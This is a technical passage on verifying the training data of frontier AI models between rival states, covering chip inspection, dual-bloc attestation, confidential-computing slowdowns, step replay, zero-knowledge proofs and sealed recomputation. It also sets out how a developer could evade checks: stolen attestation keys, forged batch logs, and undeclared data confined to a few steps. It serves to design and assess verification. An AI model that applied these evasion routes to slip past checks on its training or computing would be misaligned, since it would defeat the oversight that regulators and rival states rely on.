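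To check that a chip matches its disclosed design, a laboratory can remove a sampled chip's layers one at a time, photograph each with an electron microscope, and compare the images with the disclosed layout. It also checks that the layout corresponds to the disclosed circuit. Chip companies already use these methods, which destroy the chip, to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues propose working on many copies at once, each stripped down to a different layer, or scanning only the security module.

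The sample has to be large if the factory altered only a few chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in a thousand. If 100 chips were altered, a sample of that size would have about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% would require examining about 3% of the chips. In a fleet of one million, that means destroying about 29,500 chips, which would cost $885 million at $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues assume for an H100.

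Aarne and Petrie would reduce the need for such large samples by watching production. Each bloc would have someone on site, chips would go to randomly chosen testing facilities, and every customer would get a random selection of them. A Developer that bribed the factory could not count on receiving the altered chips.

A backdoor in the design is present in every chip, so scanning one chip is enough to capture it, but the inspectors still have to recognize it. Chip makers would also have to disclose designs they treat as trade secrets, though Baker and colleagues note reports that much of the leading AI chip technology has already been stolen.

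Open designs make this search easier. OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for the small security modules where a chip's chain of trust begins, and some commercial products, including Chromebooks, use open security designs. The Verifier would still have to confirm that the rest of the chip uses the open module, since it could be a decoy. Aarne and Petrie think that very suspicious states may insist on designing a new module together, with each side justifying every choice, so that a choice with no good explanation would stand out.

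Open modules are the part of this remedy closest to ready. No AI accelerator has a fully open design, and Gloria Z thinks hardware is a very long way from being as auditable as open-source software. Baker and colleagues count chip scanning at this scale among the more ambitious measures.

### Two makers from two blocs

Requiring attestation quotes from both Intel and AMD hardware would add little to China's confidence, since the US government could pressure both companies. To add more, the second quote would have to come from hardware made by a company in China's bloc.

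Suppose an American lab ran the same loader on an Intel processor and on a Chinese one. Both would hash every batch, and the coordinator would accept a segment only if the two logs agreed. A forger would need false signatures from makers in both countries. Each state could then rely on the log without trusting the other's maker, and other countries could rely on it as long as they thought the two would not collude.

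Parallel quotes from two processors protect only against false statements. Either processor could still leak the Developer's data, so the American lab would have to accept a Chinese chip that reads its training corpus. The scheme would also still depend on a single GPU maker, unless somebody recomputed part of the training on other hardware.

Aarne and Petrie propose a tighter version in which all traffic passes through two security processors, one from each bloc, and the device locks if their outputs differ. Both sides would still have to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures made by different blocs. Duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they don't think rules out the idea. Their proposal is still only an outline, and they leave the engineering of the paired processors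 to others.

### A separate security module

The remedies above all try to make existing kinds of chips trustworthy. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, propose adding a new component instead. A small "guarantee processor" with an open design, housed in an enclosure that shows any tampering, would monitor what an accelerator does and sign statements about it. Revealing tampering is enough to prove what data a model was trained on. The enclosure would need to disable the chip in response to tampering only if the system also had to control what the chip does in the future.

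The version that requires the least trust puts this processor on the accelerator's data path, possibly in place of the network card, where it could hash incoming batches without relying on NVIDIA's firmware to report them. Petrie and Aarne think other companies might be able to build this version without the accelerator's maker. A device that reads the GPU's memory directly would be harder to add because NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks such access, and NVIDIA might have to change that mode. Both states would still need to trust the new processor's factory and the enclosure, but those are much simpler to inspect than a GPU.

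Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. In May 2026, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described many verification methods as not ready to deploy at scale. The methods it discussed included tamper-resistant hardware.

Building the processor into the accelerator would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that makers would need one to four years to change their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If a maker began in December 2026, the transition would end between mid-2030 and late 2034. Baker and colleagues estimate that early replacement of 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost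 $120 billion. Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. Under that standard, a rival state would still depend on the makers' keys.

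## What attested training costs in speed

A Developer who trains under attestation spends extra time hashing the data, signing quotes, running inside a confidential virtual machine, and encrypting traffic both between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs. Hashing and signing add very little time. Measurements of real training jobs suggest that encrypting traffic between GPUs causes most of the slowdown.

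### Hashing and signing

Take the earlier example of a run that reads 15 trillion tokens in 90 days on 10,000 GPUs. Many tokenizers have vocabularies too large for two-byte numbers, so allow four bytes per token:

15,000,000,000,000 × 4 bytes = 60 terabytes

Using the special SHA-256 instructions in server processors, one core can hash roughly 1 gigabyte per second. *snaproot* (2026), a paper on a file-registration system, reports about 0.8 gigabytes per second on a web server, and some newer server cores reach about 1.6. At 1 gigabyte per second, hashing the 60 terabytes takes 60,000 seconds, or about 17 core-hours. Spread over 90 days, that is 7.7 megabytes per second across all the loaders, less than 1% of what one core can do. At the same rate, the JoyAI corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens would take 23 core-hours.

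The sum assumes that the loader hashes large pieces. In the *snaproot* tests, a 1-megabyte file took only 13 times as long to hash as a 1-kilobyte file, despite holding about a thousand times as much data, because starting each hash also takes time. A loader should therefore hash whole batches rather than single sequences where it can. The multiset hash needs a separate operation for every sequence, but even at the speed that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured, five cores could keep up with the run.

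Video is much bulkier. Suppose a model trains on 100 million hours of compressed video at 2 gigabytes per hour. Hashing those 200 petabytes takes about 56,000 core-hours, or 26 cores for 90 days. The loaders could instead hash the decoded frames, which are closer to what the GPU receives. At 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames per second, an hour of decoded video is 239 gigabytes. Hashing all of it in 90 days means processing 3.1 terabytes per second, which takes about 3,100 cores. Spread over 1,250 servers, that is two or three cores each. The eight-GPU server that Yin and Wang (2026) tested in *The Serialized Bridge* has 172 cores.

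Signing slows training even less. At *Laminator*'s speed, a server that produced a quote each hour for 90 days would spend about 70 seconds in total on signatures, and its GPUs could keep computing during signing.

### The processor and its link to the GPU

A confidential virtual machine slows the CPU a little because the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that throughput fell by less than 10% when language models ran entirely on Intel CPUs inside TDX and SGX. The slowdown is probably smaller in GPU training because the CPU does little of the arithmetic.

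Confidential mode hardly slows arithmetic on the GPU. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. A firewall blocks the host from accessing the GPU's memory, so the GPU does not need to encrypt what it stores there.

The main slowdown comes from moving data between the CPU and GPU. For a single program on a B300, sending data through the encrypted shared buffer cut the transfer rate from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. That is still far more than the training data requires. In the example run, each GPU needs less than 1 kilobyte of tokens and about 300 megabytes of decoded video per second.

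Each transfer also has a fixed setup time, so small, frequent transfers are slowed the most. Yin and Wang put this time at about 330 microseconds. At that rate, sending 64 megabytes takes about 6 milliseconds in one piece but about 336 milliseconds in a thousand pieces, nearly all of it setup. Asad and Grunseid measured only 3 to 6 microseconds for setting up the cipher itself, so most of the delay probably comes from the software around the encryption.

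Commands cross the same boundary. The processor tells the GPU to start each small program, and one training step can involve thousands of these launches. On a B300, each launch took 26 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 7.4, according to Verma and Drean (2026), *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* A thousand launches would add at most 19 milliseconds, which is about 0.1% of a 15-second step but over a third of a 50-millisecond step.

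Software can avoid much of this slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test by Asad and Grunseid with 181 launches per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent every launch separately, and 1.04 times as long when the GPU replayed the recording.

### Why the inference benchmarks disagree

Most published benchmarks cover inference, in which a finished model answers prompts. A model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token is a short step with its own commands and a small transfer back to the processor. The results therefore depend heavily on the software:

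- NVIDIA measured a loss of 1% to 7.5% of throughput on a B300 server, using software adapted to confidential mode.
- Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34% to 39% on one B200 with standard software, and of about 1% or less in most tests after patches that moved the blocking transfer off the program's main thread.
- In *EnclaveX*, the loss on an H200 was 35% to 63%, and it shrank as the batches grew.

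*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 that took turns serving three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, so it had to keep loading weights. Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. Once loaded, a model processed requests at about the same speed in both modes, so the slowdown came from loading. A training job loads its weights when it starts or restarts, so this result bears more on restarts than on ordinary training steps.

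None of these figures can substitute for a measurement of training speed. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection for AI workloads at up to 98% of unprotected performance, but the benchmark NVIDIA published with that figure tested only inference.

### Training on several GPUs

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied data parallelism, in which GPUs average their gradients at each step. NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that encrypted traffic between GPUs, so the researchers wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs.

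The slowdown rose steeply with the number of GPUs. With two, a step took 2 to 17 times as long, depending on the model. With four, steps took 8.7 times as long on average and 42 times as long in the worst case. With eight, steps took 16 times as long on average, and those for GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, took 82 times as long.

The slowdown comes from the way GPUs average gradients. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU passes a piece of its gradient to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. A second round then distributes the finished sums. With n GPUs, each one makes 2 × (n − 1) exchanges, and in each exchange it must encrypt and tag one piece and decrypt and check another. Lee and colleagues count this as 4 × (n − 1) operations, which is 4 for two GPUs and 28 for eight.

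PyTorch, the training library used, makes the problem worse by sending gradients in small portions while the GPU is still computing others, which saves time on ordinary hardware. GPT-2 XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, so four GPUs performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations. ResNet-50, a smaller image model, needed 5 all-reduces and 60 operations.

Larger portions greatly reduced the slowdown. At the default size of 44 megabytes, one step of GPT-2 XL took 145 transfers. At 430 megabytes it took 9, and each transfer took only 1.6 times as long, so the total encryption time fell by 90%. With four GPUs, training GPT-2 XL then took 3 times as long as it did without protection, down from 42 times. Doubling the portion size again removed only one more transfer and increased the total encryption time by half.

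These numbers are a poor forecast for current hardware. Lee and colleagues checked their programs against a real H100, but only on a one-GPU job, which has no traffic between GPUs. GPT-2 XL also trained on one example at a time, so there was little computation relative to the encryption. The experiment does show how badly software encryption can slow a job that constantly exchanges gradients.

Blackwell GPUs have circuits for the encryption and lose far less speed. Asad and Grunseid trained models on eight B200s. Verma and Drean fine-tuned models on eight B300s and on eight H200s, updating all the weights in some runs and only a small adapter in others. The table converts all the results into extra time per step, which is a different percentage from lost throughput. For example, a job that loses 20% of its throughput takes 25% longer.

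| Source | Hardware | Job | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41B model, 16-bit numbers | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 × B200 | 41B model, 8-bit numbers | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | 8 × B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, adapter only | 42% |
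| Verma and Drean | 8 × H200 | Gemma 4 31B, adapter only | 48% |

An adapter takes little compute to train, but the system still has to send most of the same commands and messages at every step, so these fixed costs take up a larger share of the time. Each pretraining step takes a lot of compute and updates every weight, so pretraining probably belongs near the top of the table, at least on one server. Verma and Drean ran each job once per mode, and both pairs of researchers work for companies that sell confidential computing.

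Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct copies by about 11%. They report a 10% loss for an all-reduce, but the speeds they give fall from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a 16% loss. Small messages slowed more, with the delay rising from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Verma and Drean found a similar fixed delay of 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell, and 9 to 13 microseconds on the H200s, where the links between GPUs carry unencrypted data. Most of the delay therefore seems to come from NVIDIA's firmware preparing each exchange, not from the encryption. If so, letting a Developer leave these links unencrypted would weaken the Verifier's evidence and gain little speed.

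Confidential mode also slows Blackwell by making the GPUs add up gradients themselves. The switch that connects them can normally do this as the gradients pass through, but in confidential mode it receives only encrypted data. Verma and Drean expect future drivers to shorten the launches but think the loss of in-switch addition is more structural.

### From one server to a cluster

A speed result for one GPU does not carry over to eight. A single GPU has no traffic with other GPUs to encrypt, which is how Asad and Grunseid could get its inference slowdown below 1%. Each launch also had more overhead in an eight-GPU group, where the whole launch took about 31 microseconds, compared with about 16 for a single GPU.

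A result for eight GPUs does not carry over to 10,000 either, because the servers have to exchange gradients over a network, and that traffic passes through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid found that only about one processor core at a time encrypts traffic for each GPU, at about 10 gigabytes per second, and that adding threads did not help.

A rough calculation shows why this could matter. The earlier model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of gradients. If the eight GPUs in a server share the exchange with other servers equally, each handles 17.5 gigabytes and sends almost twice that, about 35 gigabytes, in an all-reduce. This takes 0.7 seconds at 50 gigabytes per second, the speed of a 400-gigabit network card, and 3.5 seconds at 10 gigabytes per second. The extra 2.8 seconds would slow a 15-second step by 19%, on top of the losses inside the server.

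The real figure could be better or worse. Yin and Wang raised the B300's transfer rate from 11 to 34 gigabytes per second by running many processes at once, each with its own secure channels. A training program might also save time by transferring data while it computes, but they found that copies that normally run in the background make the processor wait in confidential mode.

The Verifier only needs to detect altered gradients, so a Developer could attach authentication tags and skip the encryption, but experiments by Lee and colleagues suggest that this would save little time. A GPU can encrypt many blocks at once, but each step in computing a tag depends on the one before, and in the experiments computing the tags became slow as transfers grew, while encryption did not.

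There is no known public measurement of a large pretraining run across many servers in confidential mode. The closest is the *ExclaveFL* test on four machines, but they combined their results only once per round, avoiding the constant exchange that makes pretraining hard. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, attestation or the start-up of the virtual machine. There is no public training benchmark for the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack, which should remove some of the trips through the processors but not those between racks.

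The percentage slowdown could be larger on newer chips. Yin and Wang ran the same serving software on two Blackwell GPUs, and it lost about 10% of its speed on the slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300. The B300 finished its arithmetic sooner, but the fixed overhead took just as long, making it a larger share of the total time.

### Extra GPU-hours for an example run

The example run takes 21.6 million GPU-hours without protection. The table applies three of the measured slowdowns to it, as well as a combined slowdown that adds the estimated 19% for traffic between servers to the 13% figure.

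| Slowdown | Basis | Length of the run | Extra GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Best result on eight B200s | 100 days | 2.4 million |
| 13% | 41B model on eight B200s | 102 days | 2.8 million |
| 27% | Llama fine-tune on eight B300s | 114 days | 5.8 million |
| 32% | 13% plus the network estimate | 119 days | 6.9 million |

If a GPU-hour costs $2, the extra computing costs between $5 million and $14 million. To finish in the original 90 days, the Developer would need 1,100 to 3,200 more GPUs, assuming speed rises in proportion to the number of GPUs. Recording the data would add a little more overhead, though the hashing calculation suggests that a well-written recorder would slow a large run by far less than the few percent that Chantasantitam and colleagues measured on small training jobs.

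A Developer would therefore hardly notice the slowdown from the batch log, but the slowdown from confidential mode is large enough to matter to a company in a close race unless its rivals have to accept it too.

### Costs other than speed

Debugging is harder in confidential mode. NVIDIA's profiler, which shows which operations are slow, turns off its GPU tracing because detailed timings could leak protected data. The GPU's event timers become unreliable and can return negative durations, so software that uses them to choose the fastest routine may pick a slower one. Asad and Grunseid could time individual launches only by switching on the GPU's debug mode, which a Verifier should reject. Engineers would have to reproduce a fault on an unattested test machine, where it might not occur.

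Restarts take longer because each server has to repeat attestation and load its weights through the encrypted link. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters using the default loader, and 8.4 seconds using a loader they wrote for confidential mode. If the whole cluster restarted once a day, using the default loader instead of the faster one would add about 70,000 GPU-hours over the run, or 0.3%. Confidential mode can also require extra restarts. Asad and Grunseid found that a finished job could leave a confidential GPU in a bad state, and one early test showed a 16% speed loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%. They rebooted between tests to prevent this.

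Software approval may be the largest of these slowdowns. The Verifier has to approve every change to the training program, the driver or the firmware before the Developer can use it. Developers often patch their software in the middle of a run, and a patch can greatly improve speed, as the ones that cut the inference loss from 39% to about 1% did. A cluster that stood idle for one day during a review would lose 240,000 GPU-hours, and ten such days would lose as many as the smallest slowdown in the table. The Developer can keep the old version running during most reviews, but not when the patch fixes a bug that has stopped the run.

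## Checking training data without trusted chips

Relying on hardware at the Developer's site to sign evidence creates the risk of a stolen key, lets chip makers forge quotes, and causes most of the slowdown. A Verifier can instead check the arithmetic, because each training step is a calculation with definite inputs. If the Developer has committed in advance to the batch, the starting weights and the resulting weights, repeating the step can expose a lie about the batch because the recomputed weights won't match.

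Several methods use this idea without trusting any chip that the Developer owns. They differ mainly in who repeats the calculation and what that party can see.

### Replaying random steps

In replay, the Developer hashes the batch, the weights and the optimizer state at every step and sends the hashes to the Verifier during the run. The Verifier later picks some steps at random. For each one, the Developer provides the batch and the starting weights, which must match their hashes. The Verifier then reruns the step and compares the result with the next weights the Developer committed to.

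As in the earlier spot checks of an unprotected GPU, the Verifier draws the steps to check only after it has the hashes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* warns that if the Verifier checks during a run, the Developer can still observe which parts of the computation it tends to check and cheat elsewhere. Waiting until the end avoids this, but the Developer then has to keep the evidence for the whole run.

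If the Verifier checks each step with probability p, k false steps all escape with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is again

1 − (1 − p)^k

At a check rate of 1%, the Verifier has a 1% chance of catching a run with one false step, about a 40% chance with 50, 63% with 100 and 95% with 299. Replay is therefore better at exposing a run that used undeclared data throughout than one that used it for only a few steps. If the example run on 10,000 GPUs takes 15 seconds per step, its 90 days contain 518,400 steps, and replaying 1% of them takes 216,000 GPU-hours. The 100 million hidden tokens would fill about four steps, so the Verifier would have a 4% chance of catching at least one. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to replay 53% of the run.

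A careful Developer can reduce k to 1 by training on approved data, secretly fine-tuning a copy of the model on another server, and recording the fine-tuned weights as the result of a single step.

The formula also assumes that the Verifier can check steps one at a time, which requires a saved copy of the model from every step. For a 70-billion-weight model, those copies would take 73 petabytes. If the Developer saves a copy only every thousand steps, the Verifier has to replay whole thousand-step segments. This takes the same amount of computation for a given p, but the Verifier is no more likely to catch fifty false steps in one segment than a single false step.

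Rounding differences can also make an honest run fail a replay. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much forcing exact repeatability slows training on eight H100s. Training a 7-billion-parameter model took 1.6% longer with short sequences and 8.2% longer with long ones. Faulty chips also corrupt results silently. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, they expect 100 to 1,000 such errors, and they list distinguishing these errors from cheating as an unsolved problem. A Verifier replaying 1% of the steps might encounter one to ten of them.

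The biggest obstacle is secrecy. Revealing a training step for checking exposes a complete copy of the model, which few companies would give a regulator and no state would give a rival. Somebody therefore has to repeat the step without letting the Verifier see the model.

### Replay by sealed software

In Liu and Sharma's scheme, the Developer's own GPUs do the replay, controlled by a companion program that the Developer is not supposed to be able to alter. After each step, the program uses a random draw derived from its signed record of the update to decide whether to replay the step, which it does 1% of the time. For the replay, it uses a compiled copy of the training step that it measured beforehand. It also limits the size of that copy, which leaves little room for hidden training data.

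Hashing every weight at each step would be slow, so the program fingerprints the weights for the record by multiplying each row by a few fixed random vectors and hashing the much smaller results. For example, if a row contains the weights 5, 3 and 4, and the only vector is 1, 2, 2 (ignoring its scale), the result is 5 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 4 × 2 = 19. Changing the 5 to a 6 gives 20, which exposes the edit. Changing two weights to make the row 7, 2, 4 still gives 19. With l vectors, an edit that leaves the results unchanged must alter at least l + 1 weights in each row it changes. A replay also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, which is more likely to catch an edit spread over many weights.

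The tests covered language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. With the largest model split across two H100s, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The Verifier can check the finished record on one processor core.

Liu and Sharma attacked their own system by adding undeclared sequences, dropping declared ones and swapping one for the other. The system caught these attacks almost every time once they reached the size that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. But the attacks were spread evenly over the run, which is the easiest case for replay because many steps are false. If only one update is false, the guaranteed chance of catching it is no better than the 1% check rate.

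They also tried to train undeclared behavior into a finished model without changing its fingerprint, but every version they reported failed the fingerprint check. In their comparison, an older statistical method that looks for signs that a model has memorized its declared data could not reliably detect added data, because a model can fit the declared data and still have learned from other data.

A Verifier can also use the rolling hashes in the record to check whether a text is absent from the training data. If none of the text's hashes appears, the declared batches did not contain it word for word, and the replays are evidence that there were no undeclared batches. An attested batch log allows the same check, but there the evidence that nothing else shaped the weights comes from the measured training program. The check reduces the Developer's privacy, because anyone with the record and a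 copy of a text could test whether the Developer used it.

The weak point is the companion program, which runs on the Developer's machine and signs the record with secret keys. Its makers protect the keys by scrambling the code to make it hard to read or modify. Liu and Sharma assume that the Developer cannot extract or imitate the program. They tested this by giving the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, which failed to produce a convincing false record in eight hours. They do not claim that the protection is complete. It may be adequate for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research models, but a state with months to study the program is a much stronger opponent. If it extracted the keys, it could fabricate whole records, as it could with a stolen attestation key, but without having to open a server. Liu and Sharma describe a version that replaces the scrambled code with a cryptographic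 proof, but their speed results are for the scrambled version.

### Proving a step without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a Verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one that shows a model was trained correctly on a committed dataset. The Verifier relies on cryptographic assumptions rather than on a chip maker, a guard or a program the Developer might tamper with.

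Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose the Developer says that multiplying the matrices A = (1 2; 3 4) and B = (5 6; 7 8) gives C = (19 22; 43 50), with semicolons separating rows. The Verifier picks the random vector (1, 2). B times this vector is (17, 23), and A times that is (63, 143). C times the vector is also (63, 143), so C passes. If the Developer had changed the 50 to 51, C would have given (63, 145). For large matrices, this check takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check and hide the numbers from the Verifier.

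GPUs complicate this because they round after each addition. The two sides of the check add numbers in different orders, so they round differently, and an honest result can fail. Existing systems avoid this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which needs no rounding along the way. They therefore prove a slightly different calculation from the one a GPU performs in ordinary training.

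Proofs of this kind are very slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, November 2026) measured VeriLoRA, a system that proves one training step of a small adapter on top of a fixed language model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, a proof took 38 seconds with 64 tokens of input, 5,000 times as long as the step itself, and 253 seconds with 2,048 tokens, 11,100 times as long. A 13-billion-parameter model needed 327 seconds and more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has. If proofs for the example run also took 11,100 times as long as the training, proving every step would take 240 billion GPU-hours.

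*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes the published system that proves the statement closest to an attested loader's. The Developer commits to its data sources, their licenses and a quota for each source. The system then proves that training drew the batches by the declared rule, respected the quotas and computed the adapter updates correctly. It needed 17 to 31 seconds per step and combined the proofs into one of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a Verifier can check in under 200 milliseconds. The system covers only adapters, and Xia and colleagues note that the paper does not report the size of the underlying model.

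Proving something about the finished model takes less computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves that committed weights reach a claimed score on given test sequences. The amount of computation does not grow with the length of training, and a 13-billion-parameter model took about two minutes per 512-token test. But a score does not show which data the model learned from, so this proof cannot replace a batch log.

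### The case for proofs at frontier scale

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs can work at frontier scale if the Developer proves only small random samples. Before training, the Developer publishes a hash of the dataset, the architecture and the starting weights. It also proves one full training step on records the Verifier picks at random. During the run, the GPUs hash six arrays per layer at every step, and taps on the cables between servers hash the traffic. When the Verifier challenges a step, the Developer reruns it and proves that randomly chosen entries of the result are correct and match the hashes.

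Checking only a few entries of each matrix saves computation. If 1% of the entries in a matrix are wrong, 4,605 random checks will all miss them with probability 0.99^4,605, or about one in 10^20. This is the replay formula applied to entries instead of steps. The proof also encodes the GPU's rounding rules, so it would cover the arithmetic the GPU actually did.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would make training a 405-billion-parameter model 2% to 10% more expensive, mostly because the GPUs must produce exactly repeatable results. Proving one full step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs. For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest proving ten steps in full and making about 10,600 smaller checks, which would cost roughly $326,000 in total.

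The measurements by Xia and colleagues are consistent with this estimate because they cover the work of proving a whole step, and the plan proves very few whole steps. But like replay, the plan could miss a change made at a single step. If the Developer swapped in secretly trained weights at one step, the ten full proofs would have a 0.01% chance of including it. The smaller checks would reach at most about a tenth of the steps, and most would examine only one operation in a step.

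Hidden data poses the same difficulty. If the Developer trains on α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the inputs catch it with probability 1 − α^(−Q). Seven checks give a 99% chance of catching a Developer who used twice the declared data. The 100 million extra tokens in the example multiply the total by only 1.0000067, so a 99% chance of catching them would take about 690,000 checks, more than the number of steps in the run. The scheme works much better for its main purpose, enforcing limits on total computing, than for enforcing a rule about every document.

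It could, however, do one job that otherwise needs protected hardware. The Developer could run an agreed classifier on random records from the committed dataset inside a proof and show, without revealing any record, that the share of forbidden material is below a limit.

No one has built the full system. It assumes a proving speed that its designers have yet to measure. They also know of no proof of the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients, for a full language model in the GPU's own number format. They call proving the backward pass the riskiest of thirteen open problems, since failure would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a working version to take about 36 months, until mid-2029. The plan does not yet cover reinforcement learning, models that send each token to a few "expert" subnetworks, or runs spread over several data centers.

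The plan also needs some trusted devices. In its strong form, the Verifier supplies and owns the network taps and can therefore trust them. The weaker form uses attested network cards, so it again relies on chip makers and their keys. Neither form captures traffic between GPUs inside one server.

### Each side brings its own computers

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, proposes a design for two rival states that share no trusted chip. In Cankaya's view, nobody has found a way to show that an advanced chip is free of tampering. The design therefore relies on simple parts that both sides can inspect, and otherwise each side needs to trust only its own machines.

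Taps in the Developer's data center hash the network traffic and send the Verifier only the signed hashes, while the Developer stores the traffic. The Verifier later picks random portions of the traffic to check. The Developer loads the matching data onto computers in a sealed room at its own facility. These computers, which have no outside connection, repeat the work and release a short answer in an agreed format, such as a pass or a fail.

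The Verifier worries that the Developer's machines will give false results, so computers from different suppliers repeat the evaluation and cross-check one another. To guard against leaks from the Verifier's machines, the Developer receives a copy of everything a tap sends out and recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The only parts both sides must trust are analog components with no digital logic, which either side can examine.

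For a rule about training data, the design could supply evidence that a loader cannot. If the tapped cables are the only way into a group of servers, the hashes cover every byte that entered, including data that bypassed the loader. They would miss data already on a server's disks or carried in by somebody, so the servers would have to start empty. The design also needs guards, cameras and inspections for as long as the system operates, and Cankaya does not expect seals or tamper-evident chips to make them unnecessary soon.

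Cankaya presents the proposal as a working draft and admits several gaps. The threat model is underdeveloped. A failed check does not distinguish cheating from a software bug or a flipped bit, so the two states would need an agreed way to investigate failures. The draft does not specify how to protect the equipment while the parties make, ship and install it, and an attacker could rehearse on replicas. The cost target, below 10% of the monitored hardware's price and ideally below 1%, is a requirement, not a measurement.

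If the rule forbids all frontier training at a site, the Verifier may not need to inspect any data. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes checking that the site's computation is compartmentalized, as serving a model to users naturally is and frontier training is not.

### The methods side by side

The first row describes the prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues.

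| Method | What it shows | Whom the Verifier trusts | Cost to the Developer | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attested loader | An agreed program read these records | Chip makers and whoever guards the servers | 5.9% for pretraining GPT-2, plus confidential mode | 8-billion-parameter fine-tune on one GPU |
| Sealed replay (Liu and Sharma) | The recorded batches produced the recorded weights | The makers of the scrambled program | Up to 19% more time | 2 billion parameters on two GPUs |
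| Proof of each step (VeriLoRA) | Every adapter update is correct | Nobody, beyond cryptographic assumptions | 5,000 to 11,100 times the step, for 7 billion parameters | One adapter step, 13 billion parameters |
| Sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | Sampled operations are correct and match the traffic | The Verifier's own network taps | 2% to 10%, estimated | None |
| Low-trust recomputation (Cankaya) | Recorded traffic fits the declared work | Its own computers, guards and inspectable parts | Target below 10% of hardware price | None |

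None of these methods has handled a frontier pretraining run. The two without a test are the ones meant for hostile states.

### Combining replay with a signed log

*Trusting What You Cannot See* combines replay with a small amount of protected hardware. Training runs on ordinary GPUs, which hash the data passing between blocks of the computation, each covering a few layers of the model over a few steps. Afterwards a TEE on a CPU recomputes randomly chosen blocks, which are small enough to fit in its memory. The Verifier never sees the weights because the recomputation happens inside the TEE. Fine-tuning language models of 8 and 14 billion parameters took 11% to 36% longer with this method. Checking one block of the larger model took between 30 seconds and two minutes, depending on the block's size.

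Storage is the harder part of this design. The larger model needed at least 179 gigabytes of saved evidence for every 2,048 training samples. At that rate, pretraining on 20 billion samples would need about 1.7 exabytes, so the Verifier would have to check the run in sections and let the Developer delete each section's evidence afterwards.

Replay can also expose a forged batch log. Suppose the Developer has stolen an attestation key and signs a log of approved cookbooks while training on forbidden biology texts. The attestation quote passes every check. At one step, a weight starts at 0.50 and the learning rate is 0.1. The biology batch gives a gradient of −0.3, so the Developer commits to a new weight of 0.53. When the Verifier replays the step with the cookbook batch from the log, it gets a gradient of 0.2 and a new weight of 0.48, which doesn't match the commitment. The Developer would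 have had to train on the cookbooks for the replay to succeed.

The replay must not run on a server that the Developer has controlled alone, because anyone who can forge the log could also forge the replay's result. Replaying 1% of the example run would keep 100 GPUs busy for 90 days, so inspectors could seal and watch a room of 100 GPUs instead of a hall of 10,000. This arrangement would also satisfy the Developer, because the weights would never leave its building.

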